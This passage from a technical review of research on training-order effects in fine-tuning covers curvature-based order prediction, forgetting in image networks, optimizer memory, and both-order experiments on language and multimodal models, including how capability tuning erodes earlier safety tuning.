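Two batches from the same task tend to have similar gradients, so their bracket is likely to be small. Switching to a different task is likely to make it large. Dherin connects this increase with the "stability gap", a sudden drop in performance on the old task right after training on a new one begins, but the paper contains no experiments.

The bracket can't account for all forgetting. If both losses were linear, both Hessians would be zero, and so would the bracket. But if their gradients pointed in opposite directions, a step on B would still undo progress on A, and by the same amount in either order. This resembles a network that has not finished learning A, where the gradient of the loss on A is not yet zero.

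### Predicting the better order in language models

Sweeney ran the first large test of the projection. Each trial used two source datasets and a third as the target. The projection, computed once at the starting weights, predicted which order would give the lower loss on the target, and Sweeney then ran both orders. Sign accuracy is the share of trials in which the predicted order was better, so guessing would score 50%.

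Language models were tested in three main settings. In instruction tuning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on categories of written instructions and responses, such as summarisation. In preference tuning, the same model was trained to favour the better-rated of two answers. In the third setting, a Llama model with about a billion parameters was trained on plain text from different sources, including patents, emails and computer code.

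| Steps on each source dataset | Instruction tuning (%) | Preference tuning (%) | Llama, plain text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 93.0 |
| 5 | – | – | 94.3 |
| 10 | – | – | 89.4 |
| 20 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| 50 | – | – | 65.3 |

The formula's accuracy after one step is strong evidence that it is right, and its accuracy after 20 steps shows that it is still useful at that point. The wrong predictions tended to be in trials where the two orders differed less in loss. At 50 steps on Llama, the predicted order was better in only 65.3% of trials, but using it removed 54.7% of the extra loss that choosing at random would have caused.

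Curvature seems to be necessary. A rule that takes less compute puts last the source whose gradient is most similar in direction to the target's. It was right on 77.5% of 204 Llama trials, compared with 93.6% for the bracket. The bracket takes fairly little compute too, because it requires only the product of each Hessian with one vector, not the whole matrix. For Llama, the prediction took 0.8 seconds, while running both orders for 20 steps per dataset took 10.8 seconds.

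Sweeney extended the method to longer sequences by scoring every pair of datasets and ranking the datasets by their total scores. With three source datasets, a version that scored all six orders picked the best one in 87.5% of trials. With 85 programming languages as sources and Python as the target, the ranking beat 99% of 500 random orders, though each language got only one training step.

Two design choices made prediction easier than it would be in practice. First, the language models trained only two weight matrices in their final layer, about 1–2% of their parameters. When Llama trained the corresponding matrices in eight layers, prediction accuracy fell to 80.9%. Second, both orders used the same batches of data, which removed noise that would otherwise have hidden the tiny differences in loss. In a test of different step sizes on Llama, the two orders differed in target loss by an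 average of 0.0003 at a step size of 0.001. A method can accurately predict the sign of such a difference even when the difference is too small to matter in practice.

The one experiment on images has this problem in an extreme form. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, was trained on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a third class as the target. Sign accuracy was 91.1%, barely above the gradient-direction rule's 88.9%. The average difference in loss between the two orders was about 0.0000002. In a separate sweep of six step sizes, accuracy was close to chance or about 60% at five of them.

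Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used the same vector to infer which training order had produced each of two finished models. Projecting the difference between their weights onto the bracket identified the order correctly in 92% of cases across four language models after one step per dataset. The signal weakened as training continued.

### Forgetting in small image networks

Kwapong tested Dherin's conjecture directly by measuring forgetting in image tasks. Each task was to distinguish a pair of classes from handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the experiments ran each dataset's 20 ordered pairs of tasks with five seeds. For CIFAR-10, one version trained a small network on features from a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and another trained a small convolutional network on the pixels.

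Forgetting of A and the order effect on A are nearly the same in these runs, so a predictor of one should also predict the other. The harder question was whether the bracket could predict forgetting early when the data for task A is no longer available.

When training on A finished, Kwapong saved the weights, the gradient, the 20 directions in which the loss on A curved most, and the curvature in each. During the first 20 steps on B, about 5% of that run, Kwapong calculated the bracket from these saved values instead of the data from A, and used its length as the warning signal.

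The two-weight example suggests why this could work. Once training on A has converged, g_A is zero, and the bracket reduces to −H_A g_B. This is the curvature of the loss on A applied to the gradient on B, so it measures how quickly steps on B create an error on A. In the example, its length is 0.75 when training switches from A to B, and the eventual forgetting is 0.75² = 0.5625. In the order B→A, both the bracket at the switch and the forgetting are zero. Bell and Lawrence's distance between tasks multiplies the same product, H_A g_B, by g_B again to get the rise in loss.

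For comparison, Kwapong used the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, a standard method for limiting forgetting. The penalty adds up the squared changes in the weights since training on A ended, counting changes more heavily in weights that mattered more for A. Kwapong used it only to predict forgetting. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with forgetting over 100 runs.

| Data and network | Accuracy on a task learned alone (%) | Bracket, slow forgetting | Penalty, slow forgetting | Bracket, fast forgetting | Penalty, fast forgetting |
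|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.9 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Clothing | 99.0 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Photographs, frozen pretrained features | 97.3 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Photographs, small convolutional network | 77.6 | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Forgetting was slow in the task-incremental runs and fast in the domain-incremental ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of forgetting speed.

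When forgetting was slow, the bracket was clearly the better predictor on all three setups where the networks learned the tasks well. It matched or beat retesting the model on the data from A, probably because the loss on A had barely risen after 20 steps, while the bracket measures how fast that loss is about to rise.

With fast forgetting, the bracket did no better than the penalty on clothing and worse on the other two. The saved summary describes the loss on A only near the weights where training on A ended, and these runs moved far from there within a few steps. Computing the bracket from A's own data at the current weights raised its correlation from 0.40 to 0.69 on digits and from 0.46 to 0.81 on the frozen features. Saving 100 directions instead of 20 hardly helped, so the summary was out of date rather than too small. The penalty depends only on how far each weight has moved, so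 it stays informative even when the weights have moved far.

The bracket failed on the small convolutional network even when computed from A's own data. The network had only half learned task A, so the loss on A still had a slope. The rise in that loss after the weights move by δ is approximately

g_A · δ + ½ δ · H_A δ.

The first term is damage from moving up the slope, and the second is damage from curvature. The bracket measures how curvature acts on each task's gradient and has no term for movement up the slope. In the well-learned setups, the slope mattered little because the gradient left on A was only 2–7% as large as the gradient on B. In the convolutional network, A's gradient was 94% as large as B's when forgetting was slow, and the slope caused 57% of the damage, making this a real-network example of the straight-slope case. Some of the failure remains unexplained, because when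 forgetting was fast, curvature caused most of the damage in this network too, and the bracket still predicted it poorly.

Kwapong's positive result for a pretrained model applies only to a small network on top of a frozen backbone. In five-task sequences with slow forgetting, the bracket still beat the penalty on digits and photographs and tied with it on clothing. But a direct estimate of the rise in A's loss, computed from the same saved summary with the two terms above, beat the bracket on digits and clothing.

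### Predictions from a different sample of data

*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) found that the bracket's predictions did not hold on data other than the batches used to make them, as they would need to for practical use.

They worked with language models that had already trained on a mixture of five text tasks using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They measured the order effect as the distance between the A→B and B→A end points, divided by the distance that the A→B run had moved. From the derivation above, this ratio is approximately ηκ, where

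κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖.

In the two-weight example κ is 0.33, so the end points differ by 10% of the movement at a step size of about 0.3. In seven language models, the same formula closely predicted this ratio, with a median measured-to-predicted value of 1.002. The measurements and predictions used the same batches.

The step size at which the difference reached 10% ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05 across models and task pairs. Within a single model and seed, it could differ about 15-fold between task pairs. In 15 of 41 cases, the difference reached 10% after movements so small that the gradient alone still predicted the effect of a single update. The fragility in the paper's title is that a model can respond predictably to each task separately while their order matters substantially. Training all of a small model's weights instead of LoRA matrices typically made κ four times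 as large, and sometimes 60 times, so order effects appeared at smaller steps.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko then took four new models, estimated the bracket from one set of 60 examples per task, trained in both orders on a second set of 60, and measured the effect on 128 others. When the same examples supplied both the bracket and the updates, the cosine between the predicted and actual differences in weights was 0.9987, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With different examples, the median cosine was 0.043. The predicted effects on loss were much less accurate than a prediction of no effect.

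The planned step size fell outside the allowed range in 73 of 120 cases, which made the overall test invalid under rules fixed in advance. The poor scores come from the remaining 47 cases, and the samples were small, so this was not a clean refutation. Still, it is a serious reason for caution about Sweeney's results. In Sweeney's pilot for preference tuning, the cosine between the bracket and the measured difference in weights averaged 0.999, so the predictions there probably benefited from sharing batches with the updates.

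*Commutator Memory* offers some evidence on the other side. It converts the bracket into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, showing which tokens' predictions would differ most between the two orders. A bracket computed from different batches recovered 82–99% of the top 20 tokens, compared with 35–49% for random directions of the same length. Both results could be right, because this overlap is a much coarser test than predicting a direction in weight space.

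### Optimizers with memory

The derivation assumes that each update depends only on the current gradient. The running averages that optimizers such as AdamW keep can create a much larger order effect.

Take the simplest case, momentum, where each update follows a running average that keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the new gradient. Starting from an average of zero, the first of two updates uses 0.1 of the first gradient. The second uses another 0.09 of the first gradient plus 0.1 of the second. The first gradient therefore counts for 0.19 in total and the second for 0.1. Swapping the tasks swaps these shares, which changes the end point by

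0.09 η (g_B − g_A).

This difference does not come from curvature. It is proportional to η rather than η², so it dominates when steps are small. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, its length is 0.0156, about 180 times the 0.00009 that the bracket contributes to the same momentum run.

*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this for a general class of optimizers and checks it on language models trained with LoRA. Cutting the step size by a factor of ten should cut the order effect by a factor of ten under momentum and a hundred under plain gradient descent. The measured exponents on step size were 0.998 and 1.988, close to the predicted 1 and 2. With AdamW, in a window of 16 steps, the first gradient had a weight of 0.815 in the final parameters and the last 0.100.

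The result applies to a short window in which the gradients hardly change. Over a long run, the contributions of separate windows partly cancel if the data is reshuffled independently in each, but they can accumulate if the order is consistent. In a single A→B run with 90% momentum and a constant gradient for each dataset, the second dataset loses about nine steps' worth of influence, regardless of the run's length. This loss matters a lot after 10 steps but little after 1,000.

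The reset between datasets described earlier removes this term in the momentum example, because each dataset's gradients then get the same weights whether that dataset comes first or second. Without a reset, an order effect may be due more to the optimizer than to the tasks.

The bracket computed for plain gradient descent is nearly useless under AdamW. On Llama, Sweeney found sign accuracies of 47.7%, 51.3%, 57.1% and 46.7% after 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps per dataset. An early version of the bracket adapted to AdamW reached 59.6% after 10 steps. A correct version would have to include AdamW's running averages in the state that the two tasks change, and Sweeney leaves that theory to future work.

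### How far one step reaches

The two-weight example can show where a one-step prediction breaks down, because the result after any number of steps has an exact formula. Suppose that training takes k plain gradient steps of size 0.1 on each task. Then

θ_AB − θ_BA = (1 − 0.9ᵏ)² × (0.75, −0.433).

The difference always points along the bracket computed at the start, and it grows from 0.01 times the bracket after one step to the whole bracket at convergence. Both orders give the same loss on B throughout, so the better order is the one whose prediction for A is closer to the target of 1.

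| Steps on each task | Prediction for A after A→B | Prediction for A after B→A | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.190 | A→B |
| 5 | 0.777 | 0.651 | A→B |
| 9 | 1.131 | 0.850 | A→B |
| 10 | 1.197 | 0.878 | B→A |
| 20 | 1.564 | 0.985 | B→A |
| Convergence | 1.750 | 1.000 | B→A |

A→B always gives a higher prediction for A than B→A does. Early in training both predictions are too low, so the higher one is better. Later the A→B model overshoots the target, and the same difference in weights makes it worse. The one-step formula correctly predicts which order gives the lower loss on A for the first nine steps and is wrong from then on, even though it gives the direction of the weight difference perfectly. It fails because the gradient of the loss on A has reversed at the weights where training ends.

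This kind of reversal is most likely when the target is one of the two tasks being trained, as it usually is in studies of forgetting. Sweeney's targets were always third datasets, whose losses are less likely to reach a minimum and start rising during the run. Sweeney attributes the falling accuracy there to the bracket changing as the weights move, which cannot happen in the two-weight model because its Hessians are constant. Both problems can occur in real fine-tuning.

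The tests also used far fewer steps than many fine-tuning runs. Prediction accuracy on Llama had fallen to 65.3% after 50 steps per dataset, while the CLIP experiments by Sun and colleagues used up to 1,000. If accuracy kept falling at a similar rate, a prediction made at the starting weights would be no better than guessing after a few hundred steps.

Kwapong's networks trained for longer, about 370 to 470 steps on each task, and the bracket still ranked the order effects well when the first task had been learned well. When forgetting was slow, its correlations with the order effect on A were 0.68 to 0.83. However, the formula predicts the distance between the two final sets of weights, and the correlations with that distance were 0.66 on digits, 0.54 on the frozen photograph features and −0.06 on clothing. The term H_A g_B on its own predicted forgetting about as well as the full bracket.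 The useful predictor over a full run therefore seems to be the curvature of the old task in the directions that the new task pushes the weights, rather than the commutator of two small steps.

That curvature has to be measured after training on the first task, while Sweeney's prediction needs only the starting model. Using the curvature to choose between A→B and B→A would mean fine-tuning on A and on B separately and comparing the two measurements, so the first half of both runs would be complete before the choice could be made.

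## Both-order experiments on pretrained language and multimodal models

Researchers have also fine-tuned pretrained language models on tasks in more than one order and compared the results, without trying to predict them from curvature. Many of these experiments are closer to ordinary fine-tuning than the tests of the bracket, because they use larger datasets and longer training. But their tasks differ in several ways at once, so a difference between orders could come from the format of the answers, the difficulty of the tasks, or how closely each task resembles the one trained last.

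### Safety tuning before and after capability tuning

A company may release a model tuned to avoid toxic or biased answers, and another developer may then tune it for their own task. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared this order with its reverse. They tuned a pretrained seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on one capability task and one safety task, for 100 steps each, with three random seeds.

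The capability tasks were multiple-choice questions about school science (ARC) and common sense (CommonsenseQA), and yes-or-no questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA 2). Among the safety tasks, ToxiGen requires the model to label a statement about a demographic group as toxic or not toxic. BBQ has multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. In SaFeRDialogues, the model must reply gracefully after someone objects to an unsafe remark.

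| Capability task | Safety task | Answer formats | Forgetting of capability task (points) | Forgetting of safety task (points) | Average lead of capability-first model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGen | Different | 0.10 | 6.87 | 4.2 |
| ARC | BBQ | Alike | 1.02 | 43.45 | 20.8 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | Different | 0.38 | 3.21 | 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGen | Different | −0.05 | 3.98 | 0.4 |
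| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | Alike | 16.87 | 46.85 | 14.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | Different | −0.03 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | ToxiGen | Alike | 9.29 | 38.05 | 14.6 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | BBQ | Different | 7.37 | 13.52 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | SaFeRDialogues | Different | −1.00 | 4.36 | 3.8 |

Formats count as alike here if both tasks ask for a lettered choice or both have only two possible answers. The last column is the final model's average accuracy on the two tasks when capability is trained first, minus the same average when safety is trained first, so it is an order effect in the strict sense.

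In all nine pairs, the model forgot the safety task more than the capability task, and training on the capability task first gave the higher final average. But capability tasks could also be forgotten, as when performance on CommonsenseQA fell almost 17 points after fine-tuning on BBQ.

Part of the gap comes from how far each task's accuracy was above guessing before the second round of tuning. The model reached only 61% on CommonsenseQA 2, about 11 points above guessing. Tuning on ToxiGen removed 84% of that margin, and the reverse order removed 92% of ToxiGen's margin, so the losses are similar on this scale. For CommonsenseQA 2 and BBQ, the ranking reverses, with the capability task losing 67% of its margin and BBQ losing 21%, if guessing among BBQ's three options scores 33%. In the other four question-answering pairs, the safety task still lost a clearly larger share of its margin.

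Ung and colleagues propose that answer format explains some of the pattern. Many of the tasks are questions with a short answer, so a model can keep the response style it learned first, which might be why safety tuning did so little harm to most capability tasks. They also point out that SaFeRDialogues, the least forgotten safety task, has a different format, in which the model writes free text and a toxicity classifier scores it. Such a classifier may give a high score to any inoffensive reply, so a small drop in score doesn't show that the model still replies gracefully.

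The table suggests that similar formats can hurt performance. The three largest losses on safety tasks, between 38 and 47 points, all come from pairs with similar formats, while no other pair lost more than 14 points. Tasks with the same format train the same outputs, much like tasks that share a head, so tuning on one can change when the model gives each answer on the other.

The forgetting measured on BBQ may be the loss of a single rule. Half of BBQ's training questions lack the information needed to answer them, and the correct choice for those is that the answer can't be known. Questions in ARC and CommonsenseQA always have a substantive answer, so tuning on them may teach the model never to choose "can't answer". A model that had lost only this rule, and still answered the other questions correctly, would score about 50% on a test split evenly between the two kinds of question. The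 measured scores were 54.6% after ARC and 51.2% after CommonsenseQA. Ung and colleagues generally saw much worse results on the unanswerable questions, which fits this explanation, but it is still a guess.

They also tested whether curvature explains forgetting. After tuning on each task, they used 50 training examples to estimate the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. If training on the first task has converged, its loss can later rise by at most half this eigenvalue times the squared distance the weights move. BBQ and ToxiGen ended in markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks, and this curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting. That agrees with Kwapong's results on small image networks. However, there were only six tasks, and the largest eigenvalue may not match the curvature in the direction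 the second task moves the weights. As an ordering rule, this means starting with the task that ends in the flatter minimum, but a developer can identify that task only by tuning on both separately.

Tuning on safety before capability gave worse results than the reverse order at several learning rates. A higher rate on the second task increased forgetting, while changing the rate on the first task had no consistent effect. When Ung and colleagues added a third training stage with 5% of the original safety data, the model recovered nearly all of its safety accuracy. This quick recovery suggests that capability tuning changed how the model answered more than it erased what the model had learned.

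Forgetting also varied across the groups in the safety data. When CommonsenseQA 2 followed ToxiGen, the worst-affected group lost 10 points more than the average. Statements about Muslims had the largest drop after all three capability tasks.

Large losses also occur outside safety tasks. *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal* (2025) fine-tuned a LLaMA-2 model of the same size on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general instructions (Alpaca) in both orders, averaging three runs. Task A, apparently GSM8K, lost 24.5 points when the model was then tuned on B, and B lost 16.7 points when the model was then tuned on A. The two tasks use different measures, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so the losses are only loosely comparable.

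In the same experiment, the score on A rose 20.2 points when A came second. The order effect on A is therefore 24.5 + 20.2 = 44.7 points, minus the gap on A between the model tuned only on A and the model tuned only on B. The results table omits that gap. Freezing the weights that moved most during tuning on each task cut the two losses to 5.7 and 4.8 points, and the gap between them from 7.8 points to 0.9. Similarly, limiting forgetting nearly removed the order effect in the rotated CLIP sequences.

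### Answer format and how it is scored

An earlier result seems to show a very strong asymmetry between writing text and choosing labels. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) tuned language models on one of four tasks, each with 6,000 training examples: writing summaries, writing questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting paraphrases. They mainly tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo model from several stages of its pretraining, and checked the pattern on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

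For each tuned model, they averaged the relative change in score over the other evaluation datasets,

(score after tuning − score before tuning) / score before tuning.

Models tuned on classification lost an average of 61.4% of their score on generation tasks. Models tuned on generation changed by 0.3% on classification, which is not statistically different from zero. The 61.4% is relative to the original score, so a summary score of 20 would fall to about 8.

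Sun and Dredze suggest that classification is a special case of generation, so a model that learns to write can still choose labels, but not the reverse. They also raise the main objection to their comparison, which is that the untuned model was near chance on classification and so had almost no classification ability to forget.

The scoring adds to the problem. For classification, the label whose first token the model scored highest was taken as its answer, so even a model that would no longer write any label still gets a valid answer. For generation, the model's text was compared with a reference text. If tuning on classification teaches a model to reply with one word, its summary score collapses even if it could still summarise. The two percentages therefore partly measure how sensitive each score is to a change in format.

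These runs also don't test task order. Sun and Dredze tuned each model once from its pretrained state, so they measured zero-shot transfer, and they didn't repeat training with different seeds. A fairer test would tune a model on classification until it does well, then on generation, and score both tasks by what the model writes.

Dividing tasks into two kinds is also too coarse. In OLMo, fine-tuning on one paraphrase dataset lowered scores on other paraphrase datasets, while fine-tuning on one sentence-inference dataset raised scores on others.

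Multimodal models, which take both images and text, show the change in format more directly. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (*Beyond Anti-Forgetting*, 2024) trained InstructBLIP and BLIP2 on image captioning and visual question answering in sequence. The models tended to write shorter captions after training on questions with short answers. BLIP2's captioning score on the Flickr30k dataset was 36 at the end of the sequence, compared with 99 after tuning on Flickr30k alone. But Flickr30k also came first in that sequence, so the model had the most further training in which to forget it.

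The best evidence for the format explanation is a later experiment in *GRID* (Tiwari, Pal and colleagues, 2025). It used prompt tuning, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a soft prompt, a short list of vectors placed before every input. The models learned 15 text tasks in a row, with a new soft prompt for each, and received no indication at test time of which prompt to use.

Models trained with Progressive Prompts, an existing method, often gave labels from other tasks or labels that no task used. For example, one answered "4.0" when the correct label was "entailment". Tiwari and colleagues' method, GRID, restricts the model's output to words in the current task's label set. On T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, this restriction removed about half of the measured forgetting. Average backward transfer over three task orders was −0.69 without it and −0.35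 with it, where −1 would be a complete loss of accuracy. But the restriction also partly reveals the task, which moves the test towards the task-incremental setting, where forgetting is usually smaller.

### Hard tasks first

Tiwari and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty with two sequences of the 15 tasks. One runs from easy tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, to hard tasks that require reasoning about a passage. The other is the reverse. They conclude that starting with hard tasks reduces forgetting, but their results support this for only some of the training methods. SHLPT, in the table, is another existing prompt-tuning method.

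| Method | Model | Backward transfer, easy to hard | Backward transfer, hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Prompts | T5-large | −0.626 | −0.635 |
| Progressive Prompts | LLaMA-2-7B | −0.683 | −0.719 |
| SHLPT | T5-large | −0.504 | −0.419 |
| SHLPT | LLaMA-2-7B | −0.594 | −0.570 |
| GRID | T5-large | −0.391 | −0.296 |
| GRID | LLaMA-2-7B | −0.457 | −0.365 |

With Progressive Prompts, the hard-to-easy order caused more forgetting than easy-to-hard in all nine models tested. With GRID, it caused less forgetting in seven models, about the same in one and more in one. With SHLPT, it caused less in all four models tested. Tiwari and colleagues cite an improvement of more than 50% in favour of hard-to-easy training, but that figure compares GRID with Progressive Prompts, not the two orders.

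The results were similar for a second pair of reversed sequences, made of nine tasks chosen to be dissimilar. With Progressive Prompts, starting with the harder tasks caused more forgetting in five of six models. With GRID, this order caused clearly less forgetting in three models and clearly more in one, and it made almost no difference in the other two.

Whether hard tasks should go first therefore seems to depend on the training method. The "easy" and "hard" labels are also based on task type rather than measured difficulty. Reversing the sequence moves all the sentiment tasks from the start to the end, so it changes the type of task the model saw last as well as the order of difficulty.

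Task difficulty may also explain the safety results. When tuned on each task alone, LLaMA-2 reached 61% to 77% on the capability tasks and 91% to 98% on the safety tasks. Training on capability first therefore meant training on the harder tasks first, and that order may have done better for this reason rather than because safety training is fragile. This explanation fits the two-task formula for linear models, under which training should start with the task that the model gets more wrong. It fits the mathematics swap less well, because if task A is GSM8K, which is probably the harder task, the model lost more by learning it first.

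### The most recent training data

Some order effects are unrelated to answer formats. In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining GPT-2 models on 159 text domains, one after another. The domains were Wikipedia topics and fields of research papers, with only text to predict and no questions or labels. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

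They compared an order in which each domain resembled the one before it with a random order.

| Model | Before training | Domain just trained, similar order | Domain just trained, random order | All domains at the end, similar order | All domains at the end, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 27.90 | 19.46 | 21.04 | 27.52 | 22.47 |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.54 | 16.58 | 16.84 | 20.11 | 19.01 |
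| GPT-2 large | 18.89 | 14.33 | 15.13 | 18.68 | 17.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.36 | 12.28 | 13.89 | 15.29 | 15.24 |

In all four models, the similar order was better for the domain just trained, and the random order produced a better finished model, though only slightly in the largest. The linear models predict this trade-off. Yıldız and colleagues shuffled the domains only once, so another random order might have done better or worse.

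The similar order covered Wikipedia first and research papers second. When Yıldız and colleagues swapped the two halves, perplexity on the domain just trained barely changed. But the finished model did substantially worse on research papers, which now came first, and better on Wikipedia, which now came last. This is the clearest recency effect among these studies.

Similarity to the latest domain also affected how well the models predicted text they had not yet trained on. They predicted astrophysics papers best just after training on physics. With the similar order, training on a new domain left the models better than the original GPT-2 on domains up to about 30 places back, and this advantage faded with distance. The effect extended to question answering in GPT-2 medium. Its arithmetic scores fell during training on Wikipedia and improved after the switch to research papers, except on nonlinear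 sciences and astrophysics. Its general knowledge scores mostly moved in the opposite direction.

RoBERTa, a model with a different architecture, showed little or no forgetting in the same experiment. Its pretraining data included Wikipedia, which may have affected the comparison.

Recency also fits the one pair of question types for which Siboni and Rostami correctly predicted an order effect in their instruction-mixture study. But resembling the last task doesn't always protect an earlier one. BBQ and ARC share an answer format, yet the model forgot BBQ badly after training on ARC. In linear models, forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, where an earlier task can use the same features as the latest one but need different answers from them.

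A small difference in the average can also hide a large recency effect. Zheng and colleagues tested the plain sequential method on their multimodal sequences in both default and reverse order. InstructBLIP averaged 59.25 over ten datasets in the default order and 57.84 in reverse, and BLIP2 averaged 45.57 and 44.86 over five. Judging by these averages, order seems not to matter much here.

The BLIP2 sequence starts with Flickr30k, though, and the reversed one ends with it. If the model reached its usual score of 99 on Flickr30k when that dataset came last, the other four datasets must have averaged only about 31, compared with 48 in the default order, where Flickr30k scored 36. The two final models would then have very different strengths. The average also combines captioning scores, which can exceed 100, with percentages of correct answers, so the weight of each dataset is arbitrary.

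Unlike in the mathematics swap, methods that reduced forgetting made BLIP2 more sensitive to task order. Across three orders, its results varied by 1.0 point with plain fine-tuning, 2.5 points with the method Zheng and colleagues propose, and 3.5 points with retraining on a few stored examples.

### Chains of software tasks

Sometimes the earlier tasks are there only to improve performance on the last one. *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with CodeBERT, a model pretrained on source code. The four tasks were finding vulnerable functions, finding similar programs, repairing bugs, and translating between Java and C#. The researchers fine-tuned CodeBERT on every possible sequence of two, three or four of these tasks, 60 in total, and scored each resulting model on the last task in its sequence. The baseline was CodeBERT fine-tuned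 directly on that task.

Task order improved performance on the target task by up to 6% and reduced it by up to 4%. These are extremes over many sequences, and they reflect both task order and which earlier tasks a sequence contains. Isolating the effect of order requires comparing sequences with the same earlier tasks and the same last task. The three-task sequences include 12 such pairs, and the four-task sequences include four such groups of six.

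Chen and colleagues examined several possible causes:

| Kind of cause | What they examined |
|---|---|
| Data | Overlap in the keywords, operators and identifiers of two datasets; similarity of CodeBERT's features for the two datasets; dataset size |
| Task | Affinity between tasks |
| Model | Probing tasks, which test what information the model's features contain; attention patterns |

The experimental set-up could also contribute to transfer between bug repair and code translation. Both tasks produce code, and when a sequence contained both, the second started from the output layers that the first had trained. Vulnerability detection and program search had their own output layers. Transfer between the two code-writing tasks could therefore pass through six extra layers, which makes them look more closely related than they would if they shared only the backbone.

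Dataset size also varies, from 11,500 examples for translation to 122,000 for repair. A repair→translation sequence puts the largest dataset before the smallest, which would favour transfer even if task content didn't matter. The results come from ten-fold cross-validation, a better check on chance than most of these studies have. But only one model was tested, and Chen and colleagues assume that other models would behave similarly because their architectures are similar.

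A developer would still need a way to find a good order without running all 60 sequences. Sweeney's more recent order prediction is one attempt, but it became less accurate as training got longer.

### What the designs leave undecided

None of these experiments varies answer format, difficulty and similarity separately, and most also let dataset size or training length differ between tasks.

| Study | What changed between orders | Training given to each task | Repeats |
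|---|---|---|---|
| Ung and colleagues | Two tasks swapped | 100 steps; about 2,240 examples, but 6,306 for SaFeRDialogues | 3 seeds |
| Chen and colleagues (software tasks) | All sequences of 2 to 4 tasks | 11,500 to 122,000 examples | 10 data splits |
| Sun and Dredze | Nothing; one tuning run from each starting point | 6,000 examples | No repeated training |
| *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal* | Two tasks swapped | 5 epochs | 3 runs |
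| Tiwari and colleagues | Whole sequence reversed | Up to 1,000 examples per class | 3 runs |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whole sequence reversed or rearranged | 5 epochs, but 1 for GQA; 20,000 to 801,000 examples | Spread shown for the default orders only |
| Yıldız and colleagues | Similar or random order; two halves swapped | One pass; research papers about five times the size of Wikipedia | One random order |

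Ung and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, since most of their datasets were equal in size and they trained the model on every task for 100 steps. But the dialogue dataset was larger, so the model made fewer passes through it. The model also forgot that dataset least, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer passes from that of the dataset's free-text format.

In the experiment by Yıldız and colleagues, the research papers were the larger half and came last before the swap. The swap makes the recency effect credible because the smaller half gained when it came last. They also capped every domain at 100,000 tokens to test whether unequal sizes were hurting performance. Perplexity got worse on almost all domains, but the cap also removed most of the training data, so this result doesn't show how much size contributes to the order effect.

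Repeated runs matter most for small differences. Chance is very unlikely to explain a 40-point loss on BBQ in three seeds. But the 1.4-point gap between InstructBLIP's two directions is reported without a spread, as are the gaps of about 0.01 to 0.05 between Tiwari and colleagues' two orders under Progressive Prompts. Tiwari and colleagues' gaps point the same way in nine models, which is some reassurance, but all nine learned the same tasks in the same two orders, so any effect peculiar to those sequences would appear in every model.

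Format would be the easiest cause to isolate. An experimenter could write both tasks in multiple-choice and free-text versions, keep the number of examples and steps equal, and run both orders of every combination. If format is responsible for BBQ's losses, they should shrink when ARC's questions require free-text answers. If the losses occur because training on ARC never rewards admitting ignorance, they should remain in either format, and adding some unanswerable science questions to ARC should reduce them.

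## How the pretrained starting point changes order effects

Most experiments on task order fix the starting model and vary the tasks, but some keep the same tasks and vary the starting model or the share of its weights that fine-tuning can change. In the two-weight model, changing the starting weights alone reversed which order was better.

Nearly all of these experiments report average forgetting, which can fall while the gap between orders grows. Without forward transfer, the average accuracies of the A→B and B→A models differ by half the difference between the forgetting of A and the forgetting of B. Suppose a network with random starting weights forgets 30 points of A and 28 of B, and a pretrained one forgets 20 and 6. Pretraining cuts average forgetting from 29 points to 13, but the gap between orders grows from 1 point to 7.

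Researchers have proposed four reasons why the pretrained starting point matters. The weights may move less during fine-tuning. The loss around them may be flatter, so the same movement raises it less. The model may already have features that the tasks share. What a network learns first may also have a lasting influence on what it can learn later.

### Pretrained weights against random weights

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, by Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), is the early reference on this question. According to *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024), they found that large pretrained image networks and transformers forget less than networks trained from scratch, and that this advantage grows with the size of the model and of its pretraining dataset. *The Importance of Being Lazy*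 (2025) recounts that larger size did not reduce forgetting in networks trained from scratch.

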